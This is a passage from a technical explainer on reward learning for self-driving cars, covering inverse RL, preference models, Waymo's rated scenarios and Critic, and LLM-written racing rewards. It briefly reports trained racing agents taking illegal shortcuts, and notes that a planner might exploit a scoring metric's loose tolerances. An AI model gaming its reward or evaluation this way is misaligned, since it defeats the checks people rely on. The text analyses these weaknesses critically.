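E is an average over the policy's driving or the human driving, and H(π) measures how random the policy is. If the policy brakes later than people do, the discriminator learns to detect late braking, and the policy can improve its score only by braking earlier. If the policy comes to drive exactly as people do, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action, so it cannot be reused as a reward in a new city.

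### Learning rules instead of a sum

The reward can also be a set of rules that people can read. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules which state that if certain conditions hold, the car must behave in a certain way. The rules combine statements such as "the acceleration is comfortable", each with a score from −1 (clearly false) to 1 (clearly true). "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the smallest score over the whole plan and "at some point" the largest. A plan that scores 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 for comfort at three moments therefore scores −0.1 on the rule "always comfortable" and fails it.

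Slightly smoothed versions of these operations have gradients, so the system can learn from recorded driving. It adjusts the thresholds inside the statements, such as how much acceleration counts as comfortable. It also adjusts weights that choose between "and" and "or", and between "always" and "at some point".

The recordings contain only good driving, so learning from them can produce a trivial rule, such as "the car is in its lane or it is not", that gives every recorded drive a good score but rules nothing out. To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues add a steady pressure towards tighter thresholds and towards "and" instead of "or". In car-following tests, every rule was trivial when they removed either pressure, and no rule was trivial at the settings they chose.

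The system was trained on nuPlan recordings from four cities, using 83 statements. The learned comfort limits were close to those from a study of passengers, for example 1.1 m/s² against 1.23 m/s² for speeding up. The limit for acceleration to the right was much less certain, at 0.95 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.51 over five runs. One rule that almost always emerged allows the car to exceed the speed limit if it overtakes at some point.

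In simulation, the system used the learned rules to choose among 15 candidate trajectories. Across all situations, the rules scored 0.92 out of 1 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 0.93 when they reacted. Rules written by experts scored 0.90 and 0.91, and a neural network that rated trajectories scored 0.79 and 0.81. The learned rules beat the experts' rules in five of nine kinds of situation with recorded traffic and in six with reacting traffic. However, the system received the other cars' recorded movements for the next four seconds, which a real car wouldn't have. A person also has to write the statements, because the system learns only how to combine them.

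### Self-play with a model of human driving

A reward taken from human driving can also be added to a written one. Self-play policies may develop conventions that no human driver shares, as Cornelisse and colleagues warned. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, train simulated drivers by self-play but compare every action with a model of human driving. The reward for one step is

r = task reward + α log π_ref(a | s)

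The task reward gives points for reaching a goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. The *reference model*, π_ref, was trained on human driving recorded by Waymo and assigns a probability to each of 200 short movements. The logarithm of this probability is closely related to the inferred rewards above. In the maximum-entropy formula, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is its reward minus a constant, so a model that predicts human driving already contains a reward for driving like a human.

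Training also includes a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference model's:

D = Σₐ π(a | o) log( π(a | o) / π_ref(a | s) )

Here o is what the simulated driver can observe, while the reference model sees the whole scene.

The two additions favor different policies. Suppose that 70% of human drivers go straight at a junction and 30% turn left. The likelihood reward is log 0.7 = −0.36 for going straight and log 0.3 = −1.20 for turning left, so it is highest for a policy that never turns. The divergence is zero only if the policy turns left 30% of the time. Penalizing the divergence amounts to adding the likelihood reward and a bonus for variety.

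The table compares results on a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The error is the distance between simulated and recorded positions.

| Training signal | Realism (0 to 1) | Error in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 |
| Goal reward and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.1 |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| Collision and off-road penalties, KL penalty | 0.74 | 4.7 |
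| The same with the likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.7 |

Almost all the improvement came from the KL penalty. With it, the drivers no longer needed points for reaching a goal. The strongest imitation model, trained only to reproduce recorded driving, is still more realistic at 0.77, but it has about 50 times as many parameters, runs at about a tenth of the speed and has more collisions. A reference model with a realism of only 0.64 still produced simulated drivers that reached 0.73, so the reference model does not have to be especially good.

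*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a planner meant for real vehicles, trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The car succeeded in 78.1% of closed-loop tests when the reward was based on the planned trajectory, and in 94.4% when it was based on what happened as the car carried out the plan. Adding an anchor to human motion raised this only to 95.2%. The anchor's main benefit was to keep the plans as close to recorded human driving as they had been after imitation.

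### Many rewards for the same driving

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem ill-posed, because several reward functions can have the same best policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every way of driving equally good.

Maximum entropy doesn't remove this difficulty entirely. It picks out one distribution of trajectories, but different rewards can produce that distribution. Suppose a reward includes points for every metre the car gets closer to its destination. Every completed trip between the same two places collects the same number of these points, so they cancel when the formula divides by Z. We therefore can't infer how many points a metre is worth from completed trips, however many we observe. A shaping potential is harmless because of the same cancellation.

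The features can also be misleading. In a simulated highway task in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expert avoids collisions and stays in the two left lanes, although the true reward only penalises collisions and leaving the road. An algorithm that matches features would assign value to the left lanes themselves.

For Abbeel and Ng this hardly matters, since their aim is to drive as well as the expert, and any reward that achieves it will do. That works as long as the car drives in conditions like those in the recordings. If the left lanes were closed, though, a car rewarded for using them would behave differently from one rewarded only for avoiding collisions. Another approach is to keep track of the uncertainty instead of settling on one reward. *SocialTraj* (2025), which predicts other drivers' movements, describes each driver by a single number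 for how much they care about others compared with themselves. It maintains a probability distribution over that number and updates it as it observes the driver's movements.

### When drivers make mistakes

Maximum entropy allows for occasional mistakes because it models drivers as choosing worse trajectories some of the time. It cannot correct for a mistake that most drivers make. If they habitually exceed the speed limit, fitting weakens the penalty for speeding until the model speeds as much as they do. The learned rule that permits speeding while overtaking is probably an example, since the law in most places makes no such exception.

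Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always choose what is best for them and only seem random because an observer can't see all their reasons. For example, a taxi driver who leaves the fastest route may need petrol. Maximum entropy is a special case of this model, so the same formula can describe both drivers who make errors and drivers who have hidden reasons. But a designer would want to remove the errors from the car's driving and keep the detours that had a good reason.

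Designers can record only skilled drivers, as Motional did, or have demonstrations ranked so that the reward can favour the better ones. Ranking requires a judge, and the next section covers what judges can contribute. Recording can also introduce errors. Chang and colleagues found that the Waymo benchmark gives a higher score to simulated drivers that repeat a collision that appears in the log only because of sensor noise.

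### What a crash costs when nobody crashes

Recorded driving is mostly uneventful. In the Las Vegas recordings that *TreeIRL* (2025) uses to test a planner, 48% of the scenarios are nominal driving, 18% show a car remaining stationary and 2% are challenging cut-ins. Crashes are far rarer. At an assumed average of 30 km/h, 500 hours of driving cover 15,000 km. Even an American driver aged 16 or 17 would have only about 0.13 police-reported crashes on average over that distance.

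Crash-free recordings show that drivers dislike crashing, but they provide little information about how strongly. Suppose the earlier example had a fourth candidate with the same progress and jerk as A but ending in a crash, and drivers chose among the four candidates 1,000 times without ever picking the crash.

| Penalty for a crash | Probability of choosing the crash | Chance of 1,000 choices without one |
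|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | About 1 in a million |
| 5 | 0.19% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0013% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 100% |

The driving record rules out a crash penalty of 3, but a penalty of 10 fits it almost as well as one of 1,000. Because the record contains no crashes, the gradient always points towards a larger penalty, though it soon becomes negligible. Many methods also subtract a small term for large weights, which stops the penalty from growing. The final penalty then depends on the size of that term, which the designer chose.

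Abbeel and Ng's results show the same weakness. Taken alone, the nice driver's collision weight of −0.077 cancels the reward for about a quarter of a second in the right lane. This penalty was enough to prevent nearly all collisions on a highway where the car could usually avoid them by changing lanes. It would be too small where avoiding a collision meant a long delay.

Most designers therefore handle crashes separately. DriveIRL uses its safety filter, and the simulated drivers in self-play receive a written penalty of 0.75 for crashing. Xiong and colleagues hope to add accident data as real deployments produce it. Records of safety drivers taking control, discussed in a later section, could also help.

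The same gap can occur for any situation that drivers rarely enter. If the recordings included no driving at very low speeds, for example, the designer could not fit a penalty for standing still to the data and would have to choose one by hand.

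## Learning the reward from judgements by people and by models

Recorded driving contains almost no crashes, so it cannot show how strongly drivers want to avoid one. But a person or a model can compare a simulated crash with another drive. People also find it easier to compare drives than to score them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) add in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, are hard to demonstrate.

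### From choices to points

The *Bradley–Terry model* connects such choices to a reward. It gives the probability that a judge prefers drive A to drive B as

P(A preferred) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

R(A) is the sum of the rewards that a neural network assigns to the steps of drive A, and R(B) is the same sum for drive B. If the sums are equal, the probability that the judge prefers A is 50%. It is 73% if R(A) is one point higher and 95% if R(A) is three points higher. This is the maximum-entropy formula from the previous section applied to two trajectories, with the judge's choice in place of the driver's.

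Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's choice. Suppose that in drive A a car waits behind a cyclist and then passes with a wide gap, while in drive B it passes at once and much closer. The untrained network gives A 1.2 points and B 1.7, so it predicts that the judge will choose A with a probability of 38%. The judge chooses A, and the loss is 0.97. To reduce the loss, training raises R(A) and lowers R(B), each in proportion to the 62% by which the prediction fell short of 100%. If each moves by 0.31 points, the scores become 1.51 for A and 1.39 for B, the predicted probability rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. The same network scores every other drive, so this judgement also changes the scores of other close passes.

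The final gap depends on how consistently people choose. If seven judges out of ten prefer A, the loss is smallest when A leads by log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 points. If all of them prefer A, a larger gap always lowers the loss. The model therefore uses agreement to measure importance, though the two often differ. If 99% of judges prefer a drive without a pointless jolt, the gap is 4.6 points. If 90% prefer scraping a parked car to endangering a cyclist, the gap is only 2.2 points, although much more is at stake.

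One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tried this with real users in a car-racing game. Users compared pairs of short clips and said whether each clip was safe, which here meant staying off the grass. If only one clip was safe, training aimed for a 100% predicted probability that the user would choose it. If both were safe and the user preferred one for another reason, such as speed, training aimed for 75%. A preference about speed could therefore produce a gap in reward between the clips of at most about 1.1 points, while a preference about safety could produce a much larger one.

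The car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down for bends and covered less of the track than the best of the others. With reasons, 500 comparisons took about 66 minutes instead of about an hour. Reasons also made the training less sensitive to careless answers. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car trained with reasons got only slightly worse, while the others got much worse. The method still needed someone to choose the 75% figure.

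The experiment also showed that a reward network may learn little of what the judge meant. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both. The network had probably learned to reward grey and penalise green.

### Choosing which drives to compare

A person can make only a few hundred comparisons in an hour, so the choice of comparisons matters. The three candidate trajectories from the previous section show why. A has progress of 1.0 and jerk of 0.8, B has 0.8 and 0.2, and C has 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose that each unit of progress adds one point and each unit of jerk subtracts k points, where k could be anything from 0 to 8.

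A judge prefers A to B only if k is below 1/3. The judge would give the same answer for nearly all possible values of k, so asking for a comparison of A and B will probably teach the system very little. A judge prefers B to C if k is below 4, and either answer to that question eliminates half the range. If the judge made no mistakes, ten questions that each halve the range could narrow k to an interval of less than 0.01.

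Sadigh and colleagues apply the same principle to many weights at once. Their algorithm constructs the pair of trajectories whose comparison should remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. Because judges make mistakes, an answer makes some combinations of weights less likely without ruling them out. In a driving simulation, this approach found the desired reward faster than asking unplanned questions or choosing from existing trajectories. The researchers then tested it with people.

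The judge has to wait while the questions are computed. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduce the wait by generating several questions together. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) prepares a pool of 7,000 questions in advance from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. Each trajectory is the best under some reward function, so the judge is in effect choosing between reward functions. The researchers left out functions that encouraged crashing, which avoids silly questions but also means the answers give little information about crashes.

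Optimising each clip to be informative may not always be worth the time it takes. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that did this. The earlier method took more than three minutes to generate each clip, so users of its best version waited about four hours in total. In their own method, the user drove for five minutes inside a learned simulator, making some mistakes on purpose, and the clips came from that drive. With the same kind of feedback, the resulting car did at least as well.

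Even well-chosen questions cannot correct for a reward that leaves out something the judge cares about. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* uses seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and a preference for the right-hand lane. A judge who objects to late braking can express that only indirectly. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) let a neural network learn an additional feature from the comparisons. The learned feature improved predictions of people's choices and differed from person to person. A car that carries many passengers would therefore need a reward for each of them or a way to combine their preferences.

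### Judging the outcome or the decision

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that judges compare clips by their *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips differently. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that is about to hit the wall but swerves and is only scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, yet most people would surely prefer the second.

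They propose that people judge *regret*, meaning how much a clip's decisions lowered the return that was still attainable. When an action has only one possible result,

regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

V\* is the value of a state if the car drives as well as possible from then on. Suppose a scrape subtracts 5 points, a crash subtracts 1,000 and nothing else affects the score.

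| | Speeding towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −1,000 | 0 |
| Regret | 1,000 | 0 |

Under the partial-return model, a judge prefers the first clip with 99% probability. Under the regret model, which replaces R(A) − R(B) with the regret of B minus the regret of A, the judge is almost certain to prefer the second.

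Knox and colleagues tested whether the regret model or the partial-return model describes people better. They taught online participants a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After excluding those who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better driving. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model. Without that data, the partial-return model had produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

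This is good evidence about people who have learned the rules and prices of a small game. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best available decision, but in traffic they would have to do so without knowing what the other drivers were about to do. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training and the wording of the question influence which they judge. Anyone collecting comparisons of drives should therefore tell the judges whether to consider outcomes or decisions.

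The choice of model also affects what the learned rewards mean. A partial-return model cannot learn a constant added to the reward for every step, because the constant does not change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length. Yet the constant can change which policy is best. When the task is to reach a destination, a reward of −1 per step favours arriving quickly, while a reward of +1 per step favours never arriving. Knox and colleagues found that this problem ruined the partial-return model's results in their grid games unless they corrected for it.

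*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The two formulas have the same form, so the algorithm fits the data well, but the number it learns for each step is minus the regret. This is in effect a reward with the ideal shaping hint already added, so a car could drive perfectly by choosing the highest-scoring action at each step. But the number is a forecast of consequences, and using it as a plain reward is risky because the unknown constant remains. If the network's scores are all slightly too high, every extra step of good driving earns points when it should score zero, and the car can raise its total score by taking a longer route.

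### Risks that a clip cannot show

Comparisons work particularly poorly for small risks. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth more than 10. But a judge who always picks the better outcome will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so the rankings do not show which action is better on average.

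The same problem arises when a car pulls out into a tight gap. Most clips will show it saving a few seconds without incident, so judges who look at outcomes will approve. The regret model assumes that people judge the decision itself, so they could object to the manoeuvre even when it succeeds, but they would need to know how risky it was. At the prices used earlier, saving a minute is worth a one-in-43-million risk of death, and nobody can tell from a video whether a manoeuvre carries that risk or one a thousand times greater.

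Judges who are shown crashes will reject them every time, which leaves the size of the crash penalty as uncertain as recorded driving does. To learn the penalty, a designer would have to ask about gambles, for example whether the judge would accept a stated chance of a crash in return for arriving a minute earlier. The judge would then be setting the penalty directly, and the video would add little.

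### Waymo's ratings of rare situations

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public effort to have experts judge difficult driving, a dataset built at Waymo. It contains 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, of events such as a scooter rider falling over or a flock of birds in the road. To find these events, the team searched driving logs automatically and had people check the results. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, the search kept 0.1% of the distance, and the people kept about a third of that.

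In each segment they rated, labellers first marked the earliest moment when the event was visible and the car had to respond. A prediction model generated up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and software reduced these to about a dozen that differed in speed and direction. The labellers chose three, including at least one that was good, and scored each from 0 to 10.

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults. Taken literally, these rules give 8 points to an unsafe trajectory with no other faults, the same score as a safe trajectory that brakes unnecessarily and drives inefficiently. Yet Xu and colleagues describe 6 as the minimum score for a safe and feasible trajectory. Raters presumably deduct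 more than 2 points for a collision in practice, but the written rules do not require it.

Ratings are public only for the 479 validation segments. Waymo used the ratings of the 1,505 test segments to score competition entries, and the 2,037 training segments have no ratings.

The raters had more information than the judges in most studies. They could see the map, the camera images and what the other road users went on to do. But those road users were responding to what the recorded car did, which may differ from the trajectory being rated. If a rated trajectory cuts in front of a van, the recorded van doesn't react, so the rater has to imagine whether its driver would have braked. The rater also has to imagine what happens after the fifth second, including whether a swerve that avoided a scooter left the car facing oncoming traffic.

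### A tolerance around each rated path

A driving system will rarely plan exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The *Rater Feedback Score* therefore measures how close the plan comes to each of them at two moments, three and five seconds ahead. Around each rated position it places a rectangle, which at speeds of 11 m/s or more has these tolerances:

| | To either side | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
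| At 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| At 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The tolerances shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values below 1.4 m/s. A plan inside the rectangle receives the full rating. Outside it, the score is

rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance from the rated position divided by the tolerance, taking whichever direction gives the larger result. The plan keeps the best of its three scores at each moment. The final score is the average over the two moments, or 4 if the average is lower.

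Suppose a plan at high speed is closest to a trajectory rated 10. After three seconds it is 1.2 m to one side, so d is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. After five seconds it is 1.5 m to one side, which is within the tolerance, so the score is 10. The average of the two scores is 8.2.

The Rater Feedback Score improves on the usual measure, which is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded car's path. If a car could safely pass an obstacle on either side, the distance error penalises a plan that takes the side the recorded driver did not. Under the Rater Feedback Score, a plan can do well on either side, provided that a rater chose both and rated them well.

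But the tolerances are large compared with the distances that matter in an emergency. At 11 m/s, a plan that passes 0.9 m to one side of a trajectory rated 10 also scores 10 at that moment, even if a cyclist is riding there. Plans of very different quality can also get the minimum score of 4. A plan that departs from the best trajectory by more than about 1.4 times the tolerance at both moments usually scores 4, whether it ends in a slightly late turn or a head-on collision. So does a good plan that resembles none of the three trajectories. The score also leaves out everything that happens between the two moments.

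Waymo's baseline is a simplified driving system built on Gemini Flash, a Google language model that also accepts images. It scored 7.14 on an internal test set. Training on the new dataset raised this to 7.22, using all the cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several plans for each situation raised it to 7.39. Xu and colleagues take these increases as support for the score, since each change should improve driving in rare situations. However, the total increase is a quarter of a point, and they give no margin of error.

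Other teams' results on the public leaderboard cover a similarly narrow range.

| System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network that predicts the path directly | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Language model, reinforcement learning on distance error | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model, which refines a random path in steps | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Language model, no reinforcement learning | 7.74 |
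| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Language model, reinforcement learning on the Rater Feedback Score | 7.99 |

The Rater Feedback Score and distance error agreed only loosely in how they ranked 19 submissions. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower Rater Feedback Score than most, while HMVLM had a larger error than many submissions and one of the highest scores. These differences don't show that the new score is a better measure of driving quality. Testing that would require letting the systems drive and checking whether those with higher scores drove better, but Waymo's tests only compare plans with ratings.

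Poutine is the clearest example of training on these judgements. It used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward, and Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved Poutine much more than AutoVLA, whose reward was distance error. They conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the measure used for evaluation. That is true almost by definition, and the two systems also differed in their training data and in how they reasoned about a scene. The result shows that a system can learn to do well on the raters' score, but the same score cannot measure whether it also learned to exploit the wide tolerances.

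### Two judges of moral dilemmas

Judgements may be most useful where nobody agrees on a formula, such as for choosing whom to endanger in an unavoidable collision. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such situations, in which a car can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward network on people's choices between pairs of trajectories, then trained a policy on a weighted mixture of 70% that reward and 30% a written safety reward.

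The preferences came from only two human annotators, both from a college population, who had never studied ethics. The policy agreed with a utilitarian rule, which always selects the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties, in 42.5% of the test situations. When the researchers trained the policy on the written reward alone, without the human preferences, its agreement with the rule peaked at 90.3%.

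Mbrice and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators' values. In about half of the situations, the policy departed from the rule by sacrificing the car's own occupants, which the annotators had tended to reward. Mbrice and colleagues also say that the annotators preferred doing nothing to redirecting harm, a well-known tendency in moral psychology. On this reading, the policy learned human ethics correctly, and people don't believe in the utilitarian rule.

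The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The trained policy sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the correct action under the utilitarian rule in 100 of the 200 situations. A reluctance to redirect harm would discourage swerving in either direction, so the annotators' values do not obviously explain the difference, and a failure of learning might. The researchers also found that the learned reward levelled off during training while the policy's performance under the utilitarian rule continued to fall. They attribute this to the reward network fitting noise in the annotators' answers, but two annotators are too few to separate noise from values.

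A larger panel would reduce the noise, but the judges would still not bear the risks they are judging. Mbrice and colleagues cite research from 2016 in which people approved of minimising casualties in the abstract but resisted it when they or their families would be at risk. Someone who watches a stranger's car steer into a wall to save pedestrians may well admire the choice but refuse to buy a car that would make it. The pedestrians might judge it differently. A reward learned from judgements therefore depends on who the judges are and where they imagine themselves in the scene, just as a written reward depends on whose interests the designer counts.

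### Language models that write and judge rewards

Human judges are slow, so researchers have tried to replace them with models. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this for a realistic racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They compared the results with GT Sophy, a Sony program that beats the best human players and was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. Their system started from a single instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". It then ran four rounds of the following steps.

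1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions as computer code.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the preferences collected so far.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a driver on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares the drivers in pairs, using video and numerical data about their movements. A Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best driver and writes comments, which go into the instructions for the next round.

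The researchers repeated the process ten times. They also ran one version that produced a single reward per round, and another in which a language model wrote the comments instead of a person. In the final tests, each driver started last in a field of 20 cars and raced for four laps. Some drivers had learned to take illegal shortcuts, so the researchers counted a driver as finishing last if it spent too long off the track or touching other cars.

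| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers that stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Drivers with a better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best driver's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance to the leader was 318 m, and a human expert's was 548 m. The automatic system could match or beat a hand-designed reward, but in most attempts it did not. The comparison favours GT Sophy because the limits came from its own worst results, so it could not fail them. It also favours the new system because the figures for its best driver are the best of ten attempts.

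Human comments made the largest difference and took little work, since a person reviewed only one driver per round. Without these comments, most of the final drivers broke the limits. Ma and colleagues observe that rewards tended to diverge in quality over the rounds when no person was involved. In that version, models wrote the reward, chose the winner and described what to improve, so a fault they did not detect, such as too much contact with other cars, could carry over into the next reward.

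The vision-language model was a fairly good judge on average, agreeing with human experts on 74% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 79%. But it relied mainly on the numerical data, which the experts did not have. With video alone, it agreed with them on only 63% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Both models are old, and newer ones may judge video better. The filter contributed little, because it needed about 100 preferences to be reliable and each run collected at most 40.

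A racing game is a favourable test because the finishing order provides an independent check on the judge, which ordinary driving lacks. AED, the reward-writing system described earlier, also relies on automatic evaluators, but its simulated road users try to cause accidents, and it is easy to check whether an accident happened. It would be harder to check a model's opinion that one uneventful drive was better than another. Ma and colleagues note that two earlier systems that wrote rewards for ordinary driving depended heavily on a person's feedback about every car they trained.

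### Waymo's Critic

Waymo uses a model as a judge on a much larger scale. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system with a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that creates traffic for it, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. For each part, Waymo trains a large "teacher" model, which is too slow for everyday use, and then trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce its results. The Critic's teacher model analyses driving and generates training signals and test sets. Its student model searches driving logs for problems and assesses driving quality.

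The Critic helps train the Driver in two ways. In simulation, the Driver learns by reinforcement learning, receiving rewards and penalties for its actions, and Waymo says the Simulator and the Critic power this process. On real roads, the Critic flags poor driving by driverless cars. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those situations, trains the Driver on them, and tests the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. The new version goes through a separate safety review before it reaches the road.

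Waymo says in a later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, that the Critic examines millions of miles of real driving each week and tens of billions in simulation. It looks for unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. People could not watch that much driving, and Waymo says the Critic lets its engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. The company also warns that the Driver risks "grading its own homework" without a good Critic.

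Some of that risk may remain. The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, which Waymo presents as an advantage. If that model failed to recognise the extended stop arm of a school bus, the Driver might pass the bus and the Critic might not flag the error. The Critic also both finds faults and confirms repairs, so a fault it cannot detect would survive both steps. Waymo's other safeguards include an independent check of each planned trajectory in the car, rider reports, and a review of the evidence by human experts before deployment. These might catch errors the Critic misses, but the posts describe no case in which they did.

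Neither post reports how often the Critic agrees with people, how many dangerous situations it misses or how many harmless ones it flags, and neither cites an independent measurement. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the later post also serves Waymo's interests, because the safety standards it recommends favour a firm with a long head start. Waymo could make the claim testable without revealing how the Critic works, for example by publishing the Critic's scores for the WOD-E2E trajectories that human raters have already judged.

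## Value networks: predicting the long-run worth of a state

Whether the reward is written or learned, the car still needs a forecast of its long-run total, which a value network provides. Nobody can look at a traffic scene and write down its correct value, so the network's training targets have to come from drives.

### Learning from whole drives or from single steps

The direct method is to let a drive finish, add up the rewards from each moment to the end, and train the network to predict that sum from the state at that moment. Researchers call the sum a *Monte Carlo target*. *Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait for the end. It borrows the Bellman equation and uses the target

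r + γV(s′)

which is the reward for one step plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state. With either target, training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the target.

Suppose a car passes through states A, B, C and D and then has a collision, which gives a reward of −100. There are no other rewards and no discounting. The car repeats this drive four times. The value estimate for each state starts at zero, and on each drive the estimates move halfway to their one-step targets, in order from A to D.

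| After drive | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −25 | −75 |
| 3 | 0 | −12.5 | −50 | −87.5 |
| 4 | −6.3 | −31.3 | −68.8 | −93.8 |

The penalty travels back one state per drive. With Monte Carlo targets, all four estimates would fall together, to −50 after the first drive and −93.8 after the fourth. (Updating D first and A last would also carry some of the penalty back to A after a single drive.)

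One-step targets look worse here because every drive is the same. Suppose instead that 100 cars drive down a narrow street and ten crash, again with a penalty of 100 points each. Ninety-nine of the cars entered from the main road, and the other entered from a side road and crashed. Monte Carlo targets give the side road a value of −100 based on that single drive. The one-step target gives it −10, the average for the street it leads into. If where a car entered doesn't affect what happens to it in the street, −10 is a much better estimate.

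But the entrance may matter, because cars from the side road might turn in without a clear view of oncoming traffic. If the state description leaves that out, the one-step target does not reflect the danger. One-step targets also depend on the network's own estimates, which are arbitrary at first, so an error in one state's value spreads to the states before it. Monte Carlo targets avoid that error but include the effects of all the chance events in the rest of the drive. Most systems use targets that fall between the two.

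### Better or worse than expected

To improve a policy, a program needs to know whether an action turned out better than the policy's usual choice in the same state. The *advantage* measures this:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the lorry example, the slower car's action-value was 31 for braking at once and −960 for waiting a second. If the policy waits one time in ten, the state is worth 0.9 × 31 − 0.1 × 960, or about −68. Braking then has an advantage of 99, and waiting has an advantage of −892. Once the policy always brakes, the state is worth 31 and the advantage of braking is zero.

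Subtracting V removes the part of the return that the action did not affect, without changing which action is best. A car in a dangerous spot will often get a poor return even after the best action, and the advantage gives that action credit for making the outcome less bad.

*Actor–critic* training updates a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic, unrelated to Waymo's Critic) together. PPO, the algorithm used to train Roach and CaRL, is an actor–critic method. An action that turns out better than expected has a positive advantage.

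*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a driver for the CARLA simulator. The input is an overhead image covering a 38 m square, with layers for the road, the route, traffic lights and the positions of other road users over the last 1.5 s, plus six measurements such as speed and steering. Shared network layers compress these inputs into a short list of numbers, which feeds two small branches. The policy branch outputs probabilities for an acceleration and for a sideways offset from the route, and a planner turns the acceleration and offset into a path for the next second. The value branch outputs a single number, V(s).

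The loss for the policy is

−average of min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

Here Â is the estimated advantage of an action, and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20% doesn't reduce the loss any further, so one lucky drive can't change the policy too much. The loss for the value network is the average of (V(s) − R̂)², where R̂ is the target return.

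Both Â and R̂ come from *generalised advantage estimation*, which blends one-step and Monte Carlo targets. It starts from the surprise at each step,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds up the present surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights:

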